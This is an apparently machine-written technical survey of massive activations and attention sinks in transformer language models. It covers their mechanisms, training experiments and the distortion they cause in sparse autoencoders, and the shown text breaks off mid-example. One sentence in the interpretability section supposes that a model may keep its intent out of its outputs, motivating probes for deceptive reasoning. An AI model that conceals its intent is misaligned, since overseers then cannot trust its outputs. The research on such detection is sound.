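# Massive Activations and Attention Sinks in Interpretability and Efficiency Engineering

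## What massive activations and attention sinks are, and why two fields study them

A massive activation is a single number inside a large language model that is hundreds or thousands of times larger than the numbers around it. An attention sink is a piece of the input, usually the very first, that receives a large share of the model's attention although it carries little relevant content. The two often occur on the same piece of text. Safety researchers study them because they distort the results of tools for looking inside models, and engineers study them because they make models harder to compress, train and run on long texts.

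### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, which follows Meta's Llama models. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Many models also put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front. The model then gives each token a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, called the token's residual stream. Each coordinate of the vector is a channel, and an activation here means the value in one channel of one token.

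The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. A block reads the residual stream and adds its result back to it:

$$\mathbf{H}_{i+1} = \mathbf{H}_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{H}_i))$$

Here $\mathbf{H}_i$ holds one row per token, and $F_i$ is the computation of block $i$. Because blocks only add to the stream, a large number written by an early block stays there until a later block cancels it by adding a number of similar size and opposite sign. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

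RMSNorm, the step in the middle of that formula, rescales each token's vector $\mathbf{h}$ to a fixed size:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of channels and $\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert$ is the vector's length. (Most models then multiply each channel by a learned gain, which the simplified formula leaves out.) The direction of the vector survives and its overall scale does not. One extreme value therefore affects every other channel. Take a vector with 4,096 channels, all equal to 1: RMSNorm leaves it unchanged. Now set one channel to 1,000. After RMSNorm that channel holds about 64, and each of the other 4,095 has shrunk from 1 to about 0.06. The next block reads a vector that points almost entirely along a single channel.

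Attention works through many parallel units called heads. For each token a head computes a query, a key and a value, all three of them short vectors. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives one score $x_j$ per token. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x)_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

The head outputs the average of the value vectors under these weights. The weights are all positive and sum to 1, so the head has to distribute its whole weight even when nothing in the text is relevant. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and all of them score 0. Each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of 1,000 irrelevant value vectors to the stream. If the first token scores 10 instead, it gets about 96% of the weight. If its value vector is also small, the head adds almost nothing.

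In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found this arrangement in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens.

### Massive activations, attention sinks and residual sinks

The name "massive activations" comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Their criterion, which they call loose, has two parts: the value exceeds 100 in magnitude, and it is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) writes it as a strict test on the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of a layer:

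$$\max(|\mathbf{h}|) > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad \max(|\mathbf{h}|) \ge 1000 \cdot \mathrm{median}(|\mathbf{h}|)$$

In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence yields roughly 40,000 activations at a middle layer, and at most four of them count as massive. The largest is 2,622, against a median of 0.2. The fifth largest, 156.9, does not qualify even though it is roughly 780 times the median, so the cutoff is a convention. The four values are in channels 1415 and 2533 whatever the text, and they occur on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Other models have them on different tokens. LLaMA2-13B has them only on the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them on words such as "and" and "of".

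Attention sinks got their name a few months earlier, from work on a practical memory problem. To generate each new token, a model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in the key-value cache. A chatbot that runs all day cannot keep them all, and the simplest solution is to keep only the latest. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. Perplexity was 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

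The cache held 1,024 tokens both times, so the entire difference came from those four tokens. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the four with line breaks, perplexity rose only to 5.60. A sink is uninformative in the sense that the model depends on the token being there but hardly at all on what the token is. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 210 studies, that high attention alone does not make a token a sink. A token that receives much attention because it answers the question at hand is not a sink.

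A residual sink is a fixed channel that is large on most tokens, whereas a massive activation appears on only a few. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both in the same channel of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. On the first token, channels 1806 and 1423 have massive activations, with values above 1,000. Channel 1423 is also a residual sink because it stays large, though less extreme, on most other tokens and across inputs. Discarding the first token before analysing this model removes the massive activations there but leaves the residual sink.

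The overlap in channel 1423 is not a general rule. Sun, Chen and colleagues had looked for it in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, using an older definition of channels that are large across many tokens. None of the 10 such channels in the smaller model or the 25 in the larger held massive activations. Qiu and colleagues compared four openly available models and also found that the three artifacts do not always occur together.

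| Model | Attention sink on a real token | Massive activations | Residual sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes, strong | Yes, above 1,000 | Yes, channel 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Weaker | None prominent; the largest value is 38.5 | Yes, channel 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | Largely absent | None | Yes |

Qwen3-Next adds a learned gate to the output of the attention mechanism, and GPT-OSS adds a learned sink outside the text. Both changes affected attention sinks and massive activations together and left a residual sink. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is reason enough not to treat "outliers" as a single phenomenon.

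### How to measure a sink

Pictures of attention weights show sinks plainly, as a bright vertical stripe under the first token, but a large model has thousands of heads and nobody can inspect them all. Gu and colleagues turned the stripe into a number. For each head they take the average attention that token $k$ receives from itself and from every later token in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}$$

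where $A_{i,k}$ is the weight that the head gives to token $k$ when it processes token $i$. The sink score of the model is the share of all its heads in which $\alpha_k$ exceeds a threshold. They chose a threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens. For comparison, a head that spread its weight evenly over all the tokens available to it would give the first token an average of about 0.07.

By this measure the first token is a sink in 77% of the heads of GPT2-XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. Random strings of tokens still produce scores between 70% and 91%, so the effect does not depend on meaning. Repeating a single token 64 times eliminates the effect in the Mistral and LLaMA models. In these models, identical tokens at the start of a text get identical vectors, so all of them carry massive activations and the attention spreads out among them. GPT2-XL, which encodes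 positions differently, still scores 62% on this input.

Gu and colleagues say that no principled method exists for choosing the score's threshold, and the score falls as texts grow longer, so only measurements at the same length are comparable. Su and colleagues present a second measure, which adds up all the attention a token receives and counts it as a sink if the sum exceeds the average over all tokens by a large factor, such as 1,000. Since each row of weights sums to 1, that average is always 1, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. With a factor of 1,000, a text of 64 tokens therefore contains no sinks by definition, even in a model that scores 99% on the first measure.

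Both measures can also miss attention that lands elsewhere. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek-V4, which has a learned sink, the first token can still receive substantial attention. The paper recommends summing the weight on every component that absorbs surplus attention and contributes little meaning.

### Two kinds of interest in the same artifacts

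Safety researchers want to study models' internals because behavioural tests leave gaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, notes that a test can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and that a model may keep its intent out of its outputs. Three tools matter most here.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large learned dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the residual stream. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, so that they can list which concepts are active when a model answers. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the model is reasoning deceptively. An attention map shows how much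 weight each token gives to each earlier one, and people read it as a rough guide to which parts of the input mattered.

Barez and colleagues are cautious about all three tools. Many SAE features may not causally affect the model's behaviour, nobody should trust a probe's alarm without a follow-up experiment, and researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention explains a model's decisions. The artifacts add a separate difficulty because they dominate the numbers that all three tools work on. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that both standard measures of SAE quality go wrong.

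Engineers encounter these artifacts when they try to make models cheaper to run and more stable. Quantization means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, which saves memory and speeds up computation. In the W4A4 format, weights and activations get four bits each, which can represent only sixteen values. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a magnitude of 2,622. If sixteen evenly spaced levels cover the range from −2,622 to 2,622, they are about 350 apart, and ordinary values round to the one or two levels nearest zero. Practical formats scale numbers in smaller groups, but an outlier still sets the range of its group.

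Long inputs are a second concern, as the streaming experiment showed, and training is a third. The artifacts help keep training stable, and Qiu and colleagues saw it fail when they simply capped activations at 100. Engineers therefore look for ways to keep training stable without extreme values.

### Capability spillover

Capability spillover is the help that safety work gives to building stronger or cheaper models. The idea comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), who call it capabilities externalities in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They warn that naive attempts at safety can backfire, and they judge research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, so a method that advances both equally does not pass. Their checklist includes efficiency and scalability among the general capabilities, so a technique that lets a model run in four bits counts as a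 capabilities advance even if the model's answers don't improve.

Whether interpretability research makes AI safer has long been disputed. The post *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* grants that many people see the field as essential for safety, but argues that it can also raise the risk from AI by making capabilities easier to improve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to mitigate such risks as an open question. The debate usually stays general because it is hard to trace who used a particular finding. Massive activations and attention sinks allow a more concrete test because interpretability researchers and efficiency engineers have both published measurements of the same few values and remedies for them.

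Correcting the tools might require or produce knowledge that improves the models, but it need not do either. Researchers might be unable to repair an SAE or a probe without first working out why models have these artifacts, and that explanation might then show engineers how to build models without them. A repair made without the explanation might still give engineers something they could use. But a researcher might subtract the offending values from a copy of the activations and leave the model as it was. Engineers who remove the artifacts for their own reasons could also make models easier to interpret.

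Xiao and colleagues discovered that the first tokens matter while trying to keep a chatbot running on long inputs. They were not trying to repair an interpretability tool. In their history of the literature, Su and colleagues date practical uses of sinks from 2023, studies of the mechanism from 2024, and systematic attempts to remove them from 2025. If engineers had their own reasons to study these artifacts from the start, a correction to a safety tool adds to capabilities only where engineers learn something from it that their own work had not already shown.

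## How massive activations form, and whether models need them

Researchers can now trace, block by block, how massive activations form in Llama-style models, but they still disagree about whether the models need them. The disagreement matters for capability spillover because engineers can simply design away massive activations if they are an accident of the architecture, but if the models need them, engineers first have to find out what they do and then supply a substitute.

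### The jump in an early feed-forward block

In every model that Sun and colleagues (2026) examined, massive activations appear abruptly in one or two early blocks, stay almost constant through the middle of the network and disappear just before the end. LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, alternating between attention and feed-forward. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, writes the extreme values into the residual stream. Later blocks add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same channels, so the extreme values barely change. Block 62 then writes values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which brings those channels back to normal.

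A feed-forward block can make this jump in one step because it multiplies two readings of the same vector. For a token whose normalized vector is $\mathbf{h}$, it computes

$$F(\mathbf{h}) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{h}) \odot W_{\text{up}}\mathbf{h}\big)$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each turn $\mathbf{h}$ into a longer list of numbers, about 11,000 in a 7B model. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones almost to zero. The operation $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $W_{\text{down}}$ mixes the products back into the channels of the residual stream.

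For the tokens that develop massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues observe that SiLU returns nearly what it receives. If we leave SiLU out, each output channel $k$ becomes a quadratic form, $F(\mathbf{h})_k \approx \mathbf{h}^\top S_k \mathbf{h}$, where the symmetric matrix $S_k$ collects the weights that lead to that channel. Any such form is a sum of squared projections of $\mathbf{h}$ onto perpendicular directions, each multiplied by its own strength (an eigenvalue of $S_k$). In ordinary channels no strength stands out. In the massive channels one strength, $\lambda_\star$, far exceeds the rest, and only its direction $\mathbf{s}_\star$ matters:

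$$F(\mathbf{h})_k \approx \lambda_\star (\mathbf{s}_\star^\top \mathbf{h})^2 = \lambda_\star\, d\, \cos^2(\mathbf{s}_\star, \mathbf{h})$$

Here $d$ is the number of channels. The paper prints the last expression without the squares, but the step before it implies them. In a model with 4,096 channels, a vector in a random direction has a squared cosine of about 1/4,096 with $\mathbf{s}_\star$, so the channel receives roughly $\lambda_\star$. A vector with a cosine of 0.9 produces about 3,300 times as much.

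All the massive channels have nearly the same direction $\mathbf{s}_\star$. A token that points that way therefore activates them all together, in fixed ratios that depend only on the channels' strengths. Most tokens have almost no component along $\mathbf{s}_\star$, so they don't produce massive activations.

The first token has such a component because it can attend only to itself. Every head gives it a weight of 1 on its own value vector, whatever the token is, so the attention block reduces to one fixed matrix:

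$$F_{\text{attn}}(\mathbf{h}^{(1)}) = W_{VO}^\top\, \mathbf{h}^{(1)}$$

This matrix turns almost any starting vector towards $\mathbf{s}_\star$. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models in the first position. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. The items that did not develop them in the first position are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings have hardly moved from their initial values. When a text repeats one token, every copy undergoes the same fixed transformation as the first, because an average of identical value vectors is the same vector whatever the weights.

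Full stops and line breaks develop massive activations through a different process from first tokens. Their embeddings point in almost the same direction as the learned gains of the early RMSNorm layers, so they are unusually large after normalization. In many early heads, such a token then attends mostly to itself, which makes its situation nearly the same as that of a first token, which can attend only to itself.

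### One input channel as the trigger

The simplification that SiLU passes its input through unchanged holds for few models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared SiLU's input and output in six models. Only in LLaMA-2-7B were the two close in both direction, measured by cosine similarity, and length. The paper keeps the quadratic amplifier but derives it without this simplification.

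Mao and colleagues began with the vector that the amplifying block reads. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, channel 894 of the first token enters that block with a value of 8.8, and every other channel of the vector stays below 2 in magnitude. Now let one input channel grow to a large value $x$ while the others stay fixed. SiLU passes the intermediate units whose gate weight for that channel is positive and shuts off those whose weight is negative. Both factors of the product grow in proportion to $x$ in the units that remain, so the output grows with its square:

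$$F(\mathbf{h}) = x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\, \boldsymbol{\omega}_j + o(x^2)$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, rescaled to length 1, and $\alpha_j$ is a strength that depends only on the trained weights. For most input channels, the strengths are spread over many columns, but for channel 894, one of the 8,192 columns accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared strengths. That column has most of its weight in the channels where massive activations appear.

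Mao and colleagues checked this with meaningless inputs. They drew random vectors from a distribution that occasionally produces large values and moved the largest value into a chosen channel. The block produced massive activations when that channel was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742. All six models have a trigger channel, though the channel differs from model to model. The trigger is a large positive value in some models and a large negative value in others.

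| Model | Layer of the amplifying block (counted from 0) | Trigger channel | Sign | Similarity of SiLU's input and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1 | 310 | positive | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 1 | 717 | positive | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1 | 894 | positive | 0.86 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | 2 | negative | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 4626 | negative | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1395 | negative | 0.23 |

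The trigger channel does not act alone, however. Mao and colleagues fed ten ordinary sentences to LLaMA-3.2-1B, changed only this channel on the first token, and measured the average share of attention that token received in the next layer. The share was 0.89 at the channel's original value of 8.8 and stayed near that level for every value down to −2.5, so setting the channel to zero leaves the sink in place. At −7.5 and below, the share fell to about 0.46 and the massive activations disappeared. Other channels of the first token probably help to keep the gate open, and only a strongly negative value overrides them. Part of the remaining 0.46 is not a sink, since a head that spread its attention evenly over the tokens visible at each position in a ten-token sentence would give the first token 0.29 on average.

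Mao and colleagues do not explain why training settles on one particular channel, or how the first token comes to have a value of 8.8 there. The fixed matrix of Sun and colleagues is the natural candidate for explaining that value.

### How an extreme token becomes a sink

The amplifier produces the large values, and RMSNorm is the reason they attract attention. After normalization, the massive channels account for nearly all of the vector's length. Because the ratios between these channels are fixed, all tokens with massive activations become almost the same vector. In LLaMA2-7B, these tokens differ from one another before the amplifying block, but their cosine similarities approach 1.0 after it.

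A head computes its keys from that vector. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of massive channels, $\tilde{h}_i$ the normalized value in channel $i$ and $\mathbf{w}_i$ the row of the head's key matrix that belongs to that channel, then the key is

$$\mathbf{k} \approx \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \tilde{h}_i\, \mathbf{w}_i$$

Such keys lie in only one or two of a head's 128 dimensions and hardly change from text to text. If a head's queries lie close to this fixed key, the first token scores far higher than all others and becomes a sink, but no sink forms if the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys. Sun and colleagues call the near-constant vector an implicit parameter because it works like a stored weight.

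On this account, a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from the other keys. Sun and colleagues tested this by training models with different numbers and sizes of heads while keeping the total size of the attention block constant. A model with 512 heads of 8 dimensions had sinks in 11.0% of its heads, and a model with 16 heads of 256 dimensions had them in 52.1%.

Other architectures produce the same result in different ways. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the 124M-parameter GPT-2, which has a learned vector for each position and a learned bias in its queries. The first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into one with massive activations, and the query biases favour those same channels. On 300 texts of 40 tokens, tokens in the second half gave the first token an average attention weight of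 0.563. Replacing the first token's position vector with the second token's cut this to 0.017, and setting the query biases to zero cut it to 0.251. Erasing the first token's embedding made almost no difference (0.561). Many models lack at least one of these parts and still have sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism covers all architectures.

The quadratic amplifier is not necessary either. Sun and colleagues replaced the feed-forward block with a single linear layer in one model and with extra attention layers in another. The largest activations were 688 and 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard design, and they built up gradually over several layers. Sinks still formed in more than half of the heads. Because so many different circuits produce the same result, it is more plausible that the result is useful to the model.

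### Models trained without the extreme values

Sun and colleagues looked for such a use by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The paper reports a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but its listed settings (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to 10 billion. Either figure is well below the original Llama models' training budget. They measured sinks much as Gu and colleagues did, with a threshold of 0.3 on 64-token texts, but counted a sink anywhere in the first half of the text.

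| Change to the standard design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on the output of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

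An RMSNorm on a block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream, so no single block can turn an ordinary activation into an extreme one. With this change, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, perplexity improved slightly, and the sinks remained. That peak is still above the usual cutoff of 100, but another variant lowered it to 92. Dynamic Tanh (DyT) squashes each channel separately, so a large value in one channel cannot shrink the others. It also removed the extreme values, and it produced more sinks than the standard design.

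In the last two rows, massive activations grow while sinks become rarer. Without weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, the largest activation tripled and fewer heads had sinks. Once the normalized vector is almost constant, a larger value in the massive channels can hardly change it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two artifacts occur together because the standard design normalizes each block's input but not its output, and that models do not need the combination.

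### Outlier-driven rescaling

Two months earlier, in January 2026, Qiu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team had published what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that outliers serve a function together with normalization, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. A very large channel makes RMSNorm shrink all the others, and the learned gain that follows then multiplies the outlier by almost zero. The outlier therefore controls the scale of the other channels while contributing very little itself.

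They express this as an upper bound. Let $r$ be the magnitude of the outlier divided by the length of the whole vector, $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest learned gain, and $\epsilon$ the gain of the outlier's channel as a fraction of $\lambda_{\max}$. The typical size of a channel after normalization is then at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \epsilon^2 r^2}$$

With a tiny $\epsilon$, an outlier with $r = 0.6$ lowers the limit to 80% of $\lambda_{\max}$, and one with $r = 0.99$ lowers it to 14%. Trained models fit this pattern. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, most gains are close to 1, but the gain falls as low as 0.004 in channel 304, which holds a residual sink. Attention sinks have the same effect through the softmax function, where a large weight on a token with a small value vector shrinks the rest of the head's output.

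Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens. The standard model had a peak activation of about 6,000 and a final loss of 1.964. Capping all activations in the residual stream at 100 or lower made training diverge early. With a cap of 1,000, training finished, but the loss spiked frequently and ended 0.006 higher. When they replaced RMSNorm with DyT, training diverged at every learning rate they tried except the lowest, which gave a final loss of 2.216. The paper reports this as an increase of 0.259, though its figures for the two models differ by 0.252. A gap of this size raises perplexity by roughly 29%, compared with 0.6% for the cap of 1,000.

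If outliers only set a scale, a model should do equally well when something else sets it. Qiu and colleagues tested this in a model that already had a learned gate on the attention output. Before each RMSNorm, they added a learned vector that multiplies each channel by its own factor before the length is computed. The peak activation fell from 2,800 to 640 and the loss improved by 0.003. In the larger model, the factor for one channel had grown to 7.19, while that channel's gain after normalization was 0.06. Training had produced a large weight in place of the large activation, and the channel still affected the vector's length and was still suppressed immediately after normalization.

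These experiments are good evidence about what outliers do, but they don't explain why a network trains better when it can rescale its vectors this way. Qiu and colleagues say this remains an open question.

### Sinks as an off switch

Over dozens of layers, the averaging that attention does makes the vectors of different tokens more and more alike, a problem known as over-mixing. *Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?* (Barbero et al., 2025) argues that attention sinks slow this process. A head that puts its weight on a first token with a small value vector adds almost nothing to the other tokens' vectors, so it causes very little mixing. One of the paper's examples is a head in Google's Gemma 7B that becomes active on apostrophes and otherwise attends to the BOS token.

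Sun and colleagues also think that sinks let a head ignore distant tokens, but their experiments link sinks to short texts. Raising the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens hardly changed the share of heads with sinks. When they excluded the first 1,024 positions from the training loss, the share fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, and it fell as low as 1.2% in other variants trained only on long contexts. These results are hard to explain by over-mixing alone, because longer texts give a head more tokens to mix and should increase the need for sinks. But Sun and colleagues measured sinks only on 64-token texts, and the long-context models were never trained to predict tokens at those positions. Part of the drop may come from testing these models on inputs for which they were not trained.

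For one kind of task a sink is unavoidable, at least with softmax attention. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves this for a task modelled on heads like the one in Gemma. Each sequence starts with a BOS token without content, and one later token carries a trigger mark. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens since BOS, including the trigger itself. At every other position it must output zero. The model is a single attention layer, whose output at position $i$ is

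$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, V\mathbf{x}^{(j)}$$

where the weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ sum to 1 and the matrix $V$ is the same at every position.

At a position without the trigger, the output must be zero, but the attention weights must still sum to 1, so they must fall on tokens that $V$ maps to almost zero. $V$ cannot map ordinary tokens to almost zero, because it has to carry their content into the average at the trigger position. BOS is the only token whose content the average does not need, so the weight on BOS must approach 1 as the permitted error shrinks. Formally, for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is an error level below which every such model, with probability at least $1-\delta$, gives BOS a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at all positions without the trigger.

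Ran-Milo also proves that the softmax rule is responsible. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. It can solve the task exactly with no weight on BOS, because a head that should do nothing can set every weight to zero. As the proofs predict, small trained softmax models developed sinks on sequences of 16 tokens, and ReLU models did not.

The theorem applies only to models built from attention layers, without feed-forward blocks or gates, and it measures error by the worst case over all possible inputs. For models with several layers, it guarantees only a sink at one position in at least one layer, and one head of a four-layer softmax model that Ran-Milo trained had no sink. The theorem also does not cover massive activations. The task marks the BOS token with a single coordinate of value 1, so a model can form the required sink without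 any extreme value. This is consistent with the 7B models that kept their sinks after their massive activations were gone.

### The protected-channel test

In June 2026 Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested a different idea of what massive activations might be for. The residual stream serves both as a scratchpad for intermediate results and as the place from which the model reads its final answer. Perhaps models improvise a stable channel because the two uses conflict. Vemula therefore split the stream in two. Every block can write to the scratch stream $D$ and erase from it. A gate $c_\ell$ at each step copies some of its content into a protected stream $C$, which no block can overwrite:

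$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\, P(D_\ell)$$

Here $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the model computes its answer from $C$ alone. If the conflict causes the outliers, $C$ should not contain any.

The protected stream still developed outlier structure. Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, compared them at matched loss, and measured the outliers with two statistics. The first is the average magnitude of the largest channel divided by that of the median channel. The second, start-token concentration, is the top channel's magnitude on the first token relative to its average over all tokens. In the larger models, the protected stream had a ratio of 7.0 and a concentration of 3.36, while the standard model had 28.3 and 1.01. A stronger penalty on copying into $C$ raised the concentration to 4.69. Vemula interprets this as evidence that outliers have a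 function, because their structure returned even though the design gave the answer a clean stream.

The result is weaker than that reading suggests. A concentration of 1.01 means that the standard model's outlier was no larger on the first token than elsewhere, as in a residual sink. The protected stream therefore did not rebuild something that the standard model had. The map $P$ also starts as an exact copy, and the outlier in $C$ sits in the same channel as the one in $D$, so training may have carried it across. The blocks still read the scratch stream through RMSNorm, which is where both Sun and Qiu locate the cause, so the design does not test their explanations. Adding normalization of queries and keys to an ordinary model also reduced the ratio to 6.8 and the concentration to 0.13 without worsening perplexity. Vemula trained each configuration once, and a 290M-parameter model is small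 for a phenomenon that is most extreme in models with billions of parameters.

### Clipping, redesign and learning rates

Part of the dispute arises because the results are about different things. The over-mixing account and the necessity proof concern attention sinks, while the 7B experiments with extra normalization concern massive activations, so they do not contradict each other. The peak activation that Sun, Qiu and their colleagues report also does not distinguish massive activations from residual sinks. When the Qwen team added a gate to attention, the peak in their 2B model fell only from 6,000 to 2,800, and they attribute the remaining peak mainly to residual sinks.

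The interventions also differ. Clipping forbids large values and changes nothing else in the network. An extra RMSNorm on each block's output limits large values too, but it gives the network another place to control scale. Similarly, in the Qwen team's experiments, capping activations at 10 made the standard model diverge but increased the loss of a model with gated attention by only 0.003. A model seems to tolerate losing its outliers when another part can do the rescaling.

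The two teams got conflicting results when they replaced RMSNorm with DyT. In the 7B experiments, the DyT model had a perplexity of 10.0, against 10.1 for the standard model. In the 2B experiments, DyT raised the loss by a quarter of a point. The most likely reason is the learning rate. Sun and colleagues used a base rate of 0.0003. The Qwen team trained their standard model at 0.0043, about fourteen times higher, and their DyT model converged only at 0.0005. Outliers may matter mostly because they let a model train at high rates. Neither team tested this directly by training both designs at both rates, and the models also differ in size and data.

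The two teams' reports of small effects are easier to reconcile. Sun and colleagues give perplexity to one decimal place, which is too coarse to show differences much below 1%. With a cap of 1,000, Qiu and colleagues found that loss rose by 0.006, which raises perplexity by about 0.6%. One team could therefore report no measurable degradation and the other harm, and both could be right about the same models.

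Together, the experiments indicate that models do not need activation values in the thousands, since several designs reach the same quality without them. Models do seem to need some way to scale down parts of the computation, which the outliers and sinks provide in the standard design. Removing them from a running model therefore requires a replacement, such as a gate or another normalization step. Subtracting the outliers from a saved copy of the activations does not affect the model, so interpretability researchers can correct a measurement this way without knowing what function the outliers serve.

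The explanation is more useful to people who build models, though less than one might expect. The extra RMSNorm that cut the peak to 520 and slightly improved perplexity was already in the image generator CogView in 2021, five years before Sun and colleagues showed how it interrupts the formation of massive activations.

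## How massive activations mislead sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns by minimizing squared error, so a few extreme activations can outweigh everything else in its training data. The SAE can then get an excellent score while reconstructing the activations for most of the text badly. Researchers who use it to look for a model's most important features may also get a different list each time they retrain it. They therefore have good reason to correct for outliers.

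### What an SAE minimizes

An SAE takes the residual stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ of one token and rebuilds it in two steps. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the steps as

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

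The encoder turns the vector into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}$, which holds one non-negative activation strength for each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining features in proportion to their strengths. Each direction is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ with length 1. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$$

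where $\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is the price of each one.

SAE designs differ in how they keep the number of active features small. Early SAEs used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the feature strengths. TopK SAEs keep the $K$ largest strengths and set the rest to zero, so training only has to minimize squared error. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero. Neither newer design penalizes a feature more for being strongly active.

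The standard quality score for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average activation.

### How a few tokens supply most of the variance

Subtracting the average activation does not remove the influence of a rare extreme value, because its average is small. Take an invented example in which one channel holds 3,000 on one token in every 128 and 0 on the others. The channel's mean is about 23, so after centering the extreme token still holds 2,977 and the others hold −23. The variance of the channel is

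$$\frac{1}{128}\cdot\frac{127}{128}\cdot 3000^2 \approx 69{,}800$$

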